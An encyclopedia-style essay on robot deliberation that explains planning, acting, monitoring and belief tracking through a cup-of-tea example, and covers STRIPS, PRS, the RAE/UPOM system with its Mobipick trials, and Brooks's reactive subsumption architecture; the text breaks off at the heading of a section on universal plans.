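# Robot deliberation: how robots reason about, justify and choose their actions in open-ended environments

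## What it means for a robot to act deliberately

Robot deliberation is the study of how a robot can work out what to do and how to do it. It draws on artificial intelligence for planning and learning, and on control engineering for keeping an arm or a wheel on its intended path. A robot arm in a car factory needs very little deliberation because its designers decided in advance what it should do, and it repeats that one task in a space engineers arranged around it. Deliberation matters for robots that work by themselves, on many tasks, in places nobody arranged for them, such as planetary rovers, rescue robots, driverless cars and, lately, robots in homes.

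The survey *Deliberation for autonomous robots* (Ingrand and Ghallab, 2017) is the usual starting point. In its definition, a robot acts deliberately when its actions are motivated by intended objectives and can be justified by sound reasoning about those objectives. Deliberation is then any computation the robot needs to act this way. The definition has three parts: an objective, a justification and a choice.

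A robot needs more than an objective to act deliberately. *Automated Planning and Acting*, a 2016 textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, compares a bird that turns its eyes and head to follow a target with a bird that bends a wire into a hook to reach food. It classes the first bird's movements as more reactive than deliberative, even though they have a purpose. The second bird has to connect several actions by cause and effect: bending the wire makes a hook, which the bird can then use to get the food.

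A robot's action is justified if a good argument leads from the robot's information and objective to that action. The argument can start from a false belief, and the robot need not explain itself to anyone. Nau (2025), in the lecture slides for *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, adds that deliberation need not imply consciousness. Justification is relative to the objective, so a robot can deliberate very well towards an end that harms somebody, and the definition does not guarantee safety.

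A robot that acts deliberately chooses both which actions to take and how to perform them, and it keeps choosing while it acts. Ghallab and his co-authors describe a hotel guest who leaves breakfast for his room, sees that the lift is on another floor, takes the stairs, and turns back after a few steps because he left his key on the table. He hardly needed a plan, but he still deliberated by watching what he was doing and changing it as he went.

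### Who does the reasoning, and when

Ingrand and Ghallab argue that robots need explicit deliberation when they face a variety of tasks and open environments. This need arises only when the robot is also autonomous, because it must then reason about new situations itself. A remotely operated surgical robot meets plenty of variety, but the surgeon does the thinking, while a welding arm runs without an operator but meets almost no variety. The need grows as either autonomy or variety increases.

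A welding arm's designers do its reasoning in advance. The arm corrects its own movements by feedback, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, but engineers design the workspace together with the robot so that few unexpected events can affect it. If one does, the arm goes into a failure mode and a person takes over. A robotic lawnmower copes with a wider range of conditions, but its designers still chose that range and the responses. On a slope steeper than they allowed for, it may stop working properly.

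People on Earth choose a Mars rover's objectives, but radio signals take minutes to reach it, so the rover must make some decisions itself, such as how to get around a rock. A home robot has the least help, because its designers have never seen the house, its owner does not want to steer it, and its next task may be one it has never done.

Ghallab and colleagues discuss eight features of an application that affect how much deliberation its robot needs. The entries below are rough judgements for four typical machines.

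| Feature | Welding arm | Lawnmower | Planetary rover | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High, with staff nearby | High | High between contacts with Earth | High |
| Variety of tasks | One | One | Several | Many |
| Variety of places | One fixed cell | Lawns within a set range | Terrain new to everyone | Every home differs |
| Interaction with people | Little | Little | At a distance | Constant |
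| Changes the robot did not cause | Few | Some | Few | Many |
| What it can observe | Nearly all it needs | Enough for mowing | Part of the terrain | One room at a time |
| Predictability of its actions | High | Fairly high | Moderate, as wheels slip | Often low |
| Cost of a mistake | A halted line, damaged parts | A missed patch; at worst an injury | Possibly the mission | From a spill to an injury |

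Not all of these features favour deliberation. Ghallab and colleagues note that where mistakes do little harm, trying again often takes less effort than thorough modelling and thought. The argument from autonomy and diversity also establishes only that somebody must have reasoned about the variety at some point, not that the robot must do so as it acts. According to the textbook, learning can compile complex deliberation into low-level responses. A robot with enough training of that kind might handle a great deal of variety without reasoning on the spot.

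### An illustration: the cup of tea

A hypothetical home robot has wheels, a camera and a single arm. Someone working at a desk asks it to bring a cup of tea from the kitchen. The door to the kitchen is shut, and an open laptop is on the part of the desk where cups usually go.

Suppose the robot runs a fixed program, which its designers tested with the door open and the desk clear. The robot closes its gripper on the cup, drives a stored route, lowers its arm to a stored position and opens the gripper. At the shut door, it stops and holds the hot tea until somebody comes if it has a bumper switch, and otherwise pushes the cup into the door. If a person opens the door in time, the robot continues to the desk and sets the tea down on the laptop's keyboard. Every step runs as the designers intended, but none of them checks for objects on the desk.

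An open-ended environment, such as a house, is one where nobody can list all the objects, events and situations when designing the robot. Designers could add a rule for doors and another for laptops, but they would then need more for a sleeping cat, a wet floor and a desk that the owner moved yesterday.

### Six functions in nested loops

Ingrand and Ghallab divide deliberation into six functions. Their abstract names five, and the body of the survey adds goal reasoning.

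*Planning* means choosing and organising actions to reach a goal, by predicting their effects and searching through possible combinations. For example, a one-armed robot cannot hold a cup and turn a door handle at the same time, so it should plan to open the door before fetching the tea.

When *acting*, a robot decides how to perform each planned step in the situation at hand. In the textbook's example, it carries out "open door" by identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it, and pulling while moving back. A sliding door requires different steps.

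*Observing* turns sensor readings into information about the world, and includes deciding where to look. Since a robot sees only part of its surroundings, it may keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world given everything it has sensed and done so far. Suppose a robot is about to put a cup down in the usual spot and starts with a probability of 0.2 that something is already there. Its camera reports an object 90% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when none is. After one such report the probability becomes (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.82, which is high enough to justify looking again before letting go of the cup.

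*Monitoring* compares what the robot predicted with what it observes, diagnoses any difference and starts a recovery. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) separates four questions that a poorly designed system treats as one: whether the robot's software accepted the request, whether the movement has ended, whether the physical effect occurred, and whether that effect satisfies what the person wanted. In the example of the tea on the keyboard, the answer is yes to the first three and no to the fourth.

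In *goal reasoning*, the robot checks whether its current goals still make sense, and changes or drops them if they do not. For example, it has no reason to complete a delivery if the recipient has left the house. *Learning* lets the robot use what it has experienced in later tasks, for instance that a particular door swings shut by itself.

These functions run in nested loops at very different speeds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts low-level body control at roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles a second, and the skills in some commercial systems at about 5 to 200. A large general-purpose model that picks the next step may take several seconds, or tens of seconds, for each decision. The faster loops therefore have to keep running while the slower ones finish. For example, the arm must keep the cup level while the robot works out what to do about the laptop.

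The innermost loop that can fix a problem handles it. If the cup starts to slip, the controller tightens the grip. If the gripper misses the cup, the robot can try from another side. If a door is locked, the robot needs a new plan, and if no route exists at all, it has to reconsider the goal. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, list three occasions on which a running behaviour returns the decision to the level above: when it finishes, when an event interrupts it, and when it reaches a maximum time. The time limit is important because without it a robot pulling at a locked door might never reconsider.

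### Commands, skills, plans and policies

A *command* is the lowest-level action, which the robot's hardware and control software execute directly, such as moving a joint to a given angle. A *skill* is a reusable behaviour that combines commands with sensor feedback, such as grasping a cup. Hu and colleagues give the standard formal definition of a skill, which has three parts: the situations in which it can start, the rule that selects its actions while it runs, and the condition that ends it. A *plan* is an organised collection of actions that the robot works out for a particular goal on one occasion. A *policy* maps what the robot perceives or believes to what it does next, in any situation the policy covers, and can come from a programmer, a computation or training.

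Planning and acting need different kinds of knowledge. A *descriptive model* specifies what an action requires and what it changes. Nau writes this as s′ = γ(s, a), meaning that action a leads from state s to state s′. Carrying the tea through the doorway requires an open door and a cup in the gripper, and afterwards the robot and cup are in the next room. This is enough to predict the result, but not to work out what to do with the handle. An *operational model* describes how to perform the action, including alternatives, loops and reactions to events. The designers of the fixed program left the laptop out of both models.

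*Foundation models*, such as those behind chatbots, are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In the terms above, a VLA is a learned policy, with no separate plan or descriptive model that an engineer could inspect.

### What has moved since 2017

The survey predates nearly all the work on foundation models in robotics, but its list of functions has held up well. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats planning, acting, monitoring, observing and learning as foundations that the new systems share with older autonomous robots. In its account, the novelty is that a foundation model now performs these functions, interpreting the goal, selecting skills and taking the results into account in its next decision. It adds that VLAs by themselves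 do not consistently track progress, adjust plans or recover from failures, so a robot can move well without deliberating well.

Learning has become more prominent since the 2016 textbook, which concentrated on models supplied by the designer and surveyed learning briefly near the end. The *Introduction* (2025) by Ghallab, Nau and colleagues to its successor treats learning as a core function, alongside planning and acting. Nau's slides give some of the reasons: handwritten models take a lot of work to build and debug, depend on their authors' original assumptions, and adapt poorly to new places.

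According to *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), earlier systems often planned once and then executed, while newer ones check their assumptions and revise the next step as they go. Ghallab and colleagues had already argued for this approach in 2016. The newer planners remain brittle because they still depend on noisy perception, incomplete memory and imperfect estimates of what the robot can do. Gammelli and colleagues describe a further change, in which designers treat the amount of reasoning as adjustable, so that a robot can reason more in difficult or dangerous situations.

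Early versions of the home robot now exist. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra to a humanoid robot with a memory for places and a library of skills. In an unfamiliar kitchen, with no training for it, the robot cleared up coffee bags and old cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view when the request came. This demonstration covered only two tasks and did not measure reliability. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino (2026) reported that a San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can clean cluttered, unpredictable homes, where earlier automation struggled. The experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

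### The safety question

Engineers can test a welding arm across the whole range of conditions they designed it for, and a person takes charge outside that range. When the robot with the tea meets a situation its designers did not foresee, nobody has checked its response beforehand, and there may be nobody in the room to step in. Its safety then depends on how it handles the situation itself.

The robot first has to notice that something is unfamiliar, which the fixed program gave it no means of doing. It then needs a safe response. Halting is not always safe, because a motionless robot holding scalding tea in a doorway is a hazard to a child running through. More capable software can fail in other ways. Gammelli and colleagues warn that data-driven models can hallucinate, perform poorly on situations unlike their training data and produce self-contradictory reasoning. *Envisioning Agentic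 Robotics* therefore places hard limits on force and speed outside the foundation model, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone.

There are four competing views on how such a robot should decide what to do. The first is that it should plan with explicit models, which let it predict the effects of its actions and let people inspect its reasons. The second is that it should act on trained or built-in responses without reasoning at run time, because the reasoning was already done during design or training. The third is that a foundation model should do the reasoning, because it has broad knowledge of doors, laptops and many other things that nobody thought to model for this particular robot. The fourth is that, however the robot makes its other decisions, a separate safety component should override the rest of the robot near a dangerous limit, and that this component should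 be simple enough for engineers to check.

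## The view that robots should plan with explicit models

On this view, a robot should have a model of its own actions that its software can compute with and an engineer can read. The robot can then predict the result of an action before it moves, and compare different ways of doing the same task. A mismatch between the predicted and actual results is a sign that something has gone wrong. The robot can also explain its choice, because a plan records how each step makes later ones possible, although the reason it gives need not be the real one.

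Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, the best-known defenders of this view, criticised their own field in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (2014) for building many planners but very few "actors", meaning systems that also work out how to carry a plan through. They thought this was one of the main reasons so few planners had reached practical use. Their example of good deliberation is a traveller going from Trento to Canberra, who books the flights in advance but leaves lunch at Milan airport and the bus from Sydney's terminal undecided. When a delay in Hong Kong disrupts the plan, the traveller revises it on the way. In their view, a plan should stay partial as long as the likely mistakes would be less trouble than the modelling and planning needed to prevent them.

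### From Shakey to the three-layer architecture

The approach goes back to Shakey, a mobile robot that the California research institute SRI worked on from 1966 to 1972. Nilsson (1984) writes in *Shakey The Robot* that it had a limited ability to perceive and model its surroundings, but it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. Its planner was STRIPS, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS* before they had finished the program.

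STRIPS represents an action as an operator with a name, a precondition and two lists of effects. The delete list holds the facts that stop being true when the robot acts, and the add list holds the facts that become true. In modern notation, if state s satisfies the precondition of action a, the next state is

s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a).

STRIPS assumes that an action leaves every fact unchanged unless the fact is on the action's add or delete list. This assumption was an answer to what logicians call the frame problem. Green's earlier system needed a separate axiom for each relation that an action left alone, for instance that boxes stay put when the robot moves, and it might have to prove after every move that a given box had not shifted.

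Nilsson and Fikes also warned readers not to confuse an operator with its associated routine. The planner applies operators to a model of the world, but the robot can move things only by running routines. Much of the trouble this view has since had comes from the gap between operators and routines. Fikes soon addressed that gap in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (1971), and Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) listed PLANEX, a program for carrying out plans, alongside STRIPS as a main component of the robot.

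In the 1980s, SRI researchers developed the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS. Its library holds procedures instead of operators, and each procedure is stored with the goal or event it serves and the conditions under which it applies. PRS picks a procedure that fits and runs it, usually without looking ahead. It became the standard example of a *belief-desire-intention* agent, which has beliefs about the world, desires it would like to bring about, and intentions, the courses of action it has committed to. Commitment saves effort because a robot that has decided to fetch the tea doesn't have to reconsider that decision with every new camera image.

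Many later robots combined both traditions in a three-layer architecture. The bottom layer runs the sensors and motors, the middle layer executes procedures and reacts to events, and the top layer plans. Remote Agent, which NASA tested on a spacecraft in 1999, also joined a planner to an executive. This arrangement is awkward because the top layer predicts with one set of models while the middle layer acts on another, and someone has to keep the two consistent.

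### Planning the cup of tea by hand

The tea errand from the previous section is small enough to plan on paper. Suppose the one-armed robot is already in the kitchen and the person's desk is in the study next door.

| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | Door shut, gripper empty | Door shut | Door open |
| Take cup | Robot in kitchen, cup in kitchen, gripper empty | Cup in kitchen, gripper empty | Holding cup |
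| Go to study | Robot in kitchen, door open | Robot in kitchen | Robot in study |
| Put cup on desk | Robot in study, holding cup | Holding cup | Cup on desk, gripper empty |

At the start, the robot and cup are in the kitchen, the door is shut and the gripper is empty. The robot can either take the cup or open the door. If it takes the cup first, it cannot open the door, because its gripper is full, and it cannot leave, because the door is shut. No action applies, so the search abandons that branch. If it opens the door first, it can then take the cup or go to the study. If it goes without the cup, it cannot reach the goal, because the table has no action for coming back. The plan that reaches the goal is to open the door, take the cup, go to the study and put the cup on the desk. The search examines seven states to find it.

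STRIPS works largely backwards from the difference between the present state and the goal. Getting the cup onto the desk requires the last action in the table, which the robot can only perform in the study. To get into the study it needs an open door, and to open the door it needs an empty gripper. Either way, the planner finds before the robot moves that it must open the door before picking up the cup. The fixed program in the previous section picked up the cup first and got stuck at the door.

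With the same model, the robot still puts the tea on the laptop, because the model contains no facts about the surface of the desk. A designer could add the precondition that nothing is on the chosen spot, but this may not help, because many planners make a *closed-world assumption*, which means they treat any fact that is neither in the model nor implied by it as false. If the laptop isn't in the model, the planner treats the spot as empty and the new precondition as met.

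### What the plan leaves out

Ghallab and colleagues think search is no longer the bottleneck. Their example is the port of Bremen, which handles millions of cars a year. The overall plan has six steps (unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver), and a person can write it down once and for all. The hard part is deciding which storage area has room, what to do with a car that arrives damaged, and how to get a truck, a gate and a ship to follow compatible procedures.

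The same is true of a single robot. "Go to the study" is one line in the table, but the robot may need one way of moving in a narrow corridor and another in an open room, and it should drive differently once it holds hot tea. Obstacle avoidance works only if the obstacles are slow enough and the space is not too cluttered, and the robot must keep checking those conditions. Precondition-and-effect models also tend to leave out changes that the robot doesn't cause. They work well where engineers have made such changes rare. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of Kiva's warehouse robots, which follow bar-code stickers on the floor to a shelf and lift it. In a house, though, people cause such changes whenever they shut doors or put things down on desks.

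Perception is especially hard to fit into the STRIPS format because the designer cannot know in advance what the robot will see. In *Hierarchical Refinement Planning, Learning*, Nau (2025) writes out the preconditions and effects of taking and putting down an object, but leaves the effect of "perceive" as a question mark.

Ghallab, Nau, Traverso and their collaborators prefer to let the planner reason with the operational models, the programs the robot actually runs, rather than keep two kinds of model and patch the plan whenever it breaks. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of this approach. Its system combines an acting component called RAE (Refinement Acting Engine), which descends from PRS, with a planner called UPOM.

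### How RAE and UPOM choose and recover

RAE's knowledge consists of *refinement methods*. Each method specifies the task or event it handles, the conditions for using it, and a program to run. The program can contain loops, tests, commands to the robot, and further tasks that need their own methods. For the task "open door", one method might use the handle, while another might push the door with the robot's base in case it isn't latched.

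When a task arrives, RAE observes the current state and collects the methods that apply. If only one applies, RAE uses it. If several apply, RAE can call the planner, UPOM, to choose among them. Without a planner, it uses the first method in an order fixed by the designer.

UPOM chooses a method by simulation. It copies RAE's current position in all its unfinished methods, picks a candidate method, and steps through its program as RAE would. Where the program calls for a command, UPOM draws an outcome at random from a model of what that command may do, including failure. Where it calls for a subtask, UPOM picks a method for that too. Each such simulation is called a *rollout*. After many rollouts, UPOM returns the candidate with the best average score. It can also stop early and return the best candidate so far, which matters when the robot has to act soon.

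The score depends on what the designer wants. Patra and colleagues use two utilities. The efficiency of a rollout is

U = 1 / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

if all n actions succeed, where cᵢ is the cost of action i, and 0 if any of them fails. The success ratio simply gives 1 to a rollout that succeeds and 0 to one that fails.

Invented numbers for the two ways of opening the door show how the choice of utility changes the robot's action. Turning the handle takes 20 seconds and works 90% of the time, while pushing takes 5 seconds and works half the time. The expected efficiency of the handle is 0.9 × 1/20 = 0.045, and that of pushing is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1, so a robot that maximises efficiency pushes. A robot that maximises success ratio turns the handle, because 0.9 is higher than 0.5. Both utilities give the same score, 0, to a push that merely fails and to one that knocks over a child behind the door.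 Patra and colleagues allow for other utilities that penalise bad states, but somebody has to think of those states and decide how heavily to penalise them.

UPOM does not know these averages at first and has to divide its rollouts between the candidates. It tries every candidate once, and from then on picks the method m with the highest value of

Q(m) + C × √(log N / N(m)),

where Q(m) is the average score so far, N(m) is how often UPOM has tried m, N is the number of rollouts for the task, and C sets how much it explores. Suppose that after ten rollouts it has tried the handle twice, with an average of 0.05, and pushing eight times, with an average of 0.1. With C at 0.1, the handle comes to 0.157 and pushing to 0.154. The next rollout goes to the handle, whose average is lower but rests on only two tries. As the rollouts accumulate, the averages dominate and the choice settles on pushing.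 Patra and colleagues prove that the choice converges on the best method, provided that rollouts run to the end and nothing outside the robot's control intervenes. "Best" here means best among the methods in the library, judged by the model's own probabilities.

RAE then runs the chosen method one step at a time. It keeps a separate stack of unfinished work for each task and event, so it can advance another stack while a slow command finishes. When the method reaches a subtask, RAE observes the world again before choosing a method for it. Nau points out that this has an advantage over following a stored plan. If the first action happens to make the second unnecessary, for example because the door swings wide open, RAE can take that into account in its new choice.

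If the push fails, RAE marks that method as tried and looks for another that applies in the current situation. If none is left, the failure passes up to the parent task, so a robot with no way to open the door may look for a different way to deliver the tea. Patra and colleagues stress that this is not backtracking. A robot that has spilled the tea cannot return to an earlier state and try something else, as a search program can.

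### Results in simulation and on the Mobipick robot

Patra and colleagues tested the system in five simulated domains, including search and rescue with ground and aerial robots, a warehouse, and a building where some doors close unless a second robot holds them. They generated 50 problems for each domain and ran each one 50 times, for a total of 12,500 runs per setting. With as few as five rollouts per choice, the robots were markedly more efficient than when they used RAE without a planner, and they retried sharply less often. The success rate rose more gradually, up to about 250 rollouts. Planning helped most in domains with dead ends, where one bad choice can make a task impossible to complete.

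The gains were uneven. In a comparison at 1,000 rollouts, the planner raised the success ratio with 95% confidence in two domains and with only 85% confidence in two more. In the warehouse, performance dipped slightly at 250 rollouts, apparently because concurrent tasks interfered with each other. Most of the figures are relative to RAE without planning, so they don't show absolute success rates. The only other planner in the comparison was an earlier one from the same group, which took more than twice as long.

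A more serious limit is that the robots' actions were also simulated, and the planner's states were identical to the simulator's. Events such as bad weather could still surprise the robots, but the experiment could show little about what happens when the model describes the world badly, which is the main worry about models.

Five years later, *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) tested RAE and UPOM on a physical robot, Mobipick, which has a wheeled base and one arm with a camera on it. The robot had to find objects on two tables and carry them to a third within a time limit, without knowing beforehand where the objects were. Its designers gave it a list of possible object types, a value for each, and an estimate of how often it would succeed in collecting each one. UPOM ran 100 rollouts for every choice, which took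 about one second.

The utility this time rewards objects more if they arrive early:

U = Σ R(o) × (c₁ + c₂ e^(−kC)),

where the sum runs over the delivered objects, R(o) is the value of object o, C is the total cost up to its delivery, k sets how fast the reward decays, and c₁ and c₂ add up to 1. With c₁ and c₂ at 0.5 and k at 0.1 (again invented numbers), an object worth 10 brings in 8.0 if it arrives at cost 5, and 5.7 if it arrives at cost 20.

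| Trial | Utility | Objects collected | Planning time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport box available | 47.45 | 4 of 4 | 42 s | 500 s |
| No box | 32.09 | 4 of 4 | 41 s | 549 s |
| Objects spread out | 27.69 | 2 of 4 | 22 s | 359 s |
| Arm failure | 27.49 | 3 of 4 | Not reported | 396 s |
| Navigation failure | 35.83 | 3 of 4 | 29 s | 453 s |
| Perception failure | 32.73 | 3 of 4 | 29 s | 425 s |

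The robot's use of the box is the best evidence here for planning with explicit models. The box had no value of its own, and the robot had no rule for preferring it. UPOM chose it because the robot delivered more objects sooner in simulated rollouts that used it. But Lima and colleagues had handwritten the method for carrying things in a box, so the robot chose well between known options rather than inventing a new one.

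In the failure trials, retrying helped the robot recover. When the robot failed three times to reach a table, RAE sent it to another, then later back to the first, where it collected objects. When a cable snagged on the arm and triggered the emergency stop, RAE kept retrying but could resume only after an operator freed the system.

These were six trials, each run once, with no rival system for comparison. They show that the method runs on a physical robot at a tolerable speed, but not how reliable it is or whether a simple script with a retry loop would have done as well. The simulations compared RAE with and without UPOM, and the same comparison on the robot would have been useful.

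### What it costs to write and search a model

*Deliberation for autonomous robots* lists lower deployment cost among the purposes of deliberation. The argument is that engineers can reuse general models instead of programming each application from scratch, and it has some merit. The search-and-rescue domain of Patra and colleagues has only 16 methods and 14 types of action, but filling in different robots, places and objects produces 8,766 method instances and 2.7 million possible actions.

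Someone still has to write the models. Using one model for both planning and acting removes the problem of consistency, but Lima and colleagues acknowledge that it adds initial work, since every low-level routine needs a simulated version and a way to detect whether it succeeded. Experts supplied the costs and probabilities for Mobipick, and the collection rates drew on measurements from the robot. Outside robotics, an expert needed about three months to build models for recovering computer networks from attack, though part of that time was spent waiting for missing software features. A home robot would need methods for far more tasks than either of these applications.

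The usual reply to this objection is learning. Patra and colleagues trained small neural networks on the planner's own decisions. One network picks a method when there is no time to plan, and in four of the domains its pick matched the planner's between 65% and 91% of the time. Another estimates how a rollout would end so that the planner can cut it short, which saved about 88% of the computing time. Both networks make better use of existing methods, but neither produces new ones, and Patra and colleagues leave learning methods to future work. They suggest ways to learn individual actions, but their experiments do not show a robot learning its whole library that way.

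Searching a model can also take a lot of computation. A model with n true-or-false facts has 2ⁿ possible states, so thirty facts allow more than a billion. Deciding whether a STRIPS-style problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on the hardest cases. Practical problems are often much easier, and hierarchical methods help a great deal. The search-and-rescue domain has up to 9.6 × 10¹⁶ states, but UPOM chose between only 2.4 methods at a time on average, and a rollout took about 19 steps. This speed seems to come from the designer's work in writing the methods, which rule out nearly everything the robot could do, including any good solution that nobody wrote down.

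Another way to save time is to accept a plan that is good enough and replace it when it stops working. Rezende Silva, John and colleagues (2026), in *Plan your Self-Adaptation!*, do this with PLANTA, a system that plans a robot's tasks together with changes to the robot's set-up. For example, an underwater robot inspecting a pipeline may have to search at a lower altitude if the water is murky, or recover a thruster if it fails. PLANTA does not use probabilities for such events, partly because they are hard to estimate. It plans from the current observed state and replans when a condition it monitors makes the plan invalid. In a ground-navigation scenario, its median planning time was a third that of a method that computes an optimal policy, and its peak memory use was 6.84 times smaller. The two methods' routes were almost equally long and left almost the same battery charge.

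This result supports explicit models and weakens the complaint that planning is too slow for a working robot. But replanning helps only with changes that the robot can detect and that its model connects to the plan. If the model does not require a clear desk for putting down the cup, the laptop will not trigger a new plan.

### Reasoning about what the robot has not seen

Mobipick failed to detect four of the five objects it left behind in its six trials. One of the four was a mustard container that its vision system recognised only from favourable angles and distances. When the system's confidence fell below 0.5, it did not report the container, so RAE had no record of it. Running more rollouts would not have helped, because none would have included the container.

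The planning tradition has a standard remedy, which is to plan over beliefs instead of states. The previous section updated a belief about an object that stayed where it was. The general rule also allows for change. If b(s) is the robot's probability for state s, and the robot then performs action a and receives observation o, its new belief is

b′(s′) = η × P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

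The sum gives the predicted probability of each state the world may now be in. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, and η scales the results so they add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the robot had reached a probability of 0.82 that something was on the desk. Suppose that while it drives round for a better view, there is a 30% chance that the owner clears the spot if it is occupied and a 10% chance that the owner puts something there if it is clear. The predicted probability that the spot is occupied is then 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.59. The camera now detects nothing, which happens 10% of the time when an object is there and 95% of the time when there isn't one. The new probability is (0.59 × 0.1) / (0.59 × 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.95), or about 0.13. Whether that is low enough for the robot to let go of a cup of tea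 there depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Such belief tracking would have given Mobipick a reason to look again. If the robot starts with an even chance that the mustard is on a given table, and its camera misses the mustard 40% of the time, then seeing nothing lowers the probability only to about 0.29 (assuming no false alarms). The actual system recorded an object as absent when the detection was weak. Its utility function also assigned no value to looking. As a result, Lima and colleagues report, the first calls to the planner in each trial found nothing of value because the robot had not yet discovered any objects. In such cases, RAE falls back on a method it has not tried.

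An exact belief over thirty true-or-false facts needs more than a billion probabilities, and a plan has to cover the different things the robot might observe along the way, so robots that track beliefs have to approximate. Updating a belief also only moves probability between states already in the model. The robot can keep the mustard as a possibility because the designers listed it, but it cannot assign a probability to a kind of object that nobody listed.

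Defenders of explicit models reply that planning need not assume a closed world. Ghallab and colleagues want a robot to reason about facts it lacks, plan observations to find them, and fetch new models when it needs them, for example from an online library that describes an unfamiliar device. RAE takes a first step by letting any variable have the value "unknown", and Mobipick's objects begin with unknown positions. However, locating a known object is still much easier than dealing with an unknown one.

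A well-chosen abstraction can narrow that difference. If the robot must see a bare surface before it sets down a cup, one condition covers the laptop, the cat and anything else on the desk, so the designer does not have to list them. Such conditions are probably explicit modelling's best answer to open-ended environments, but they do not specify what the robot should do next. It may be fine to slide a newspaper aside but a bad idea to slide a sleeping cat. Patra and colleagues concede that their system has no general way to infer from common sense that a situation calls for extra care. It needs a method written for that situation, and without one the planner would find only that every available method fails.

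## The view that robots should act without reasoning at run time

Difficulties like these led some roboticists to conclude that a robot should not search a model while it acts. A model of a house goes out of date whenever somebody moves a chair, and one wrong entry, such as a cluttered desk recorded as clear, can spoil every plan that depends on it. People also cross a room or pick up a cup without working out the steps, because they have practised. If designers or a training process can supply good responses beforehand, the robot only has to produce the one that fits its current sensor readings.

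Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, requires a reactive robot to respond to changes around it. The fixed program that put the tea on the laptop does not meet this standard, because it ran through its steps without checking whether they worked.

### Brooks's layers

In the 1980s, most mobile robots processed information in stages, from sensing to mapping to planning to motor control. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected that such a robot cannot run until every stage is built, and that changing one stage can force changes in its neighbours. He divided the problem by behaviour instead. In his *subsumption architecture*, each layer adds something the robot can visibly do. Engineers build and debug the lowest layer, then leave it unchanged and add the next one on top.

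A layer consists of small modules that send each other short messages over fixed wires. The modules share no memory, and no central module controls them. The first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers and a ring of twelve sonars.

Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything. One module turns the sonar echoes into a rough map of nearby obstacles, and another halts the robot if something is directly ahead. A third treats every obstacle as the source of a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. The robot moves in the direction of the combined force if that force is large enough. With this layer alone, Allen sat in an open space until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors.

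Layer 1 makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and another adds it to the forces from layer 0. Suppose the heading pulls straight ahead with strength 1, and an obstacle one metre to the left pushes with the same strength. The robot then veers 45 degrees to the right. If the obstacle is two metres away, it pushes with strength 1/4 and the robot veers about 14 degrees. The combined command replaces layer 0's own steering command for a set time, which Brooks calls suppression. The rest of layer 0 keeps running, so the emergency halt works whatever layer 1 does.

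Layer 2 sends Allen to distant places. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer stops the wandering, looks for a long stretch of free space and gives layer 1 a heading towards it. If a person steps in the way, the lower layers steer around them, and layer 2 then corrects the heading using a record of how far the robot has moved. Sometimes a sonar error led Allen to choose a goal behind a wall. It then stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. After a few idle seconds it looked for another goal, without diagnosing what had gone wrong.

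Brooks also listed higher levels, including one for planning changes to the world, so at this stage he had not rejected planning altogether. But he had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. His evidence was that the robot had wandered for a few hours without a collision, among people who took care to move slowly.

### The argument against a central model

Four years later, Brooks (1990) took a stronger position in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, arguing that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should sense it again instead of consulting a stored description. He also doubted that one description could serve every task. To reach some bananas, a robot needs to represent boxes and positions, but to judge whether the bananas are rotten it needs something quite different. In a layered robot, each behaviour takes only what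 it needs from the sensors, so engineers do not have to merge all the readings into one consistent picture.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and mammals 250 million years ago, while expert knowledge goes back only a few hundred years. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. This is weak evidence for how to build a robot because, as he acknowledged, the same timeline could also mean that progress sped up once symbols appeared. He rejected that reading because symbol-based robots performed worse than his, a judgement based on the robots of the 1980s.

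His robot Herbert is a better example. It wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. A laser system lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm's behaviours made it reach when they detected that the wheels had stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract as if the robot had found it on a desk. The same reflex would presumably have closed the fingers on other objects too, such as a full cup of tea.

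Brooks acknowledged that he had not solved how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, among other problems, and that nothing guarantees useful overall behaviour from simple parts. When critics bet that some change to the surroundings would make his robots fail, he accused them of "puzzlitis", a taste for obscure cases. He argued that trying to cover every such case makes a system more complicated and so less robust. This defence is reasonable for obscure cases, but it does not extend to ordinary ones such as a laptop on a desk.

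### Universal plans

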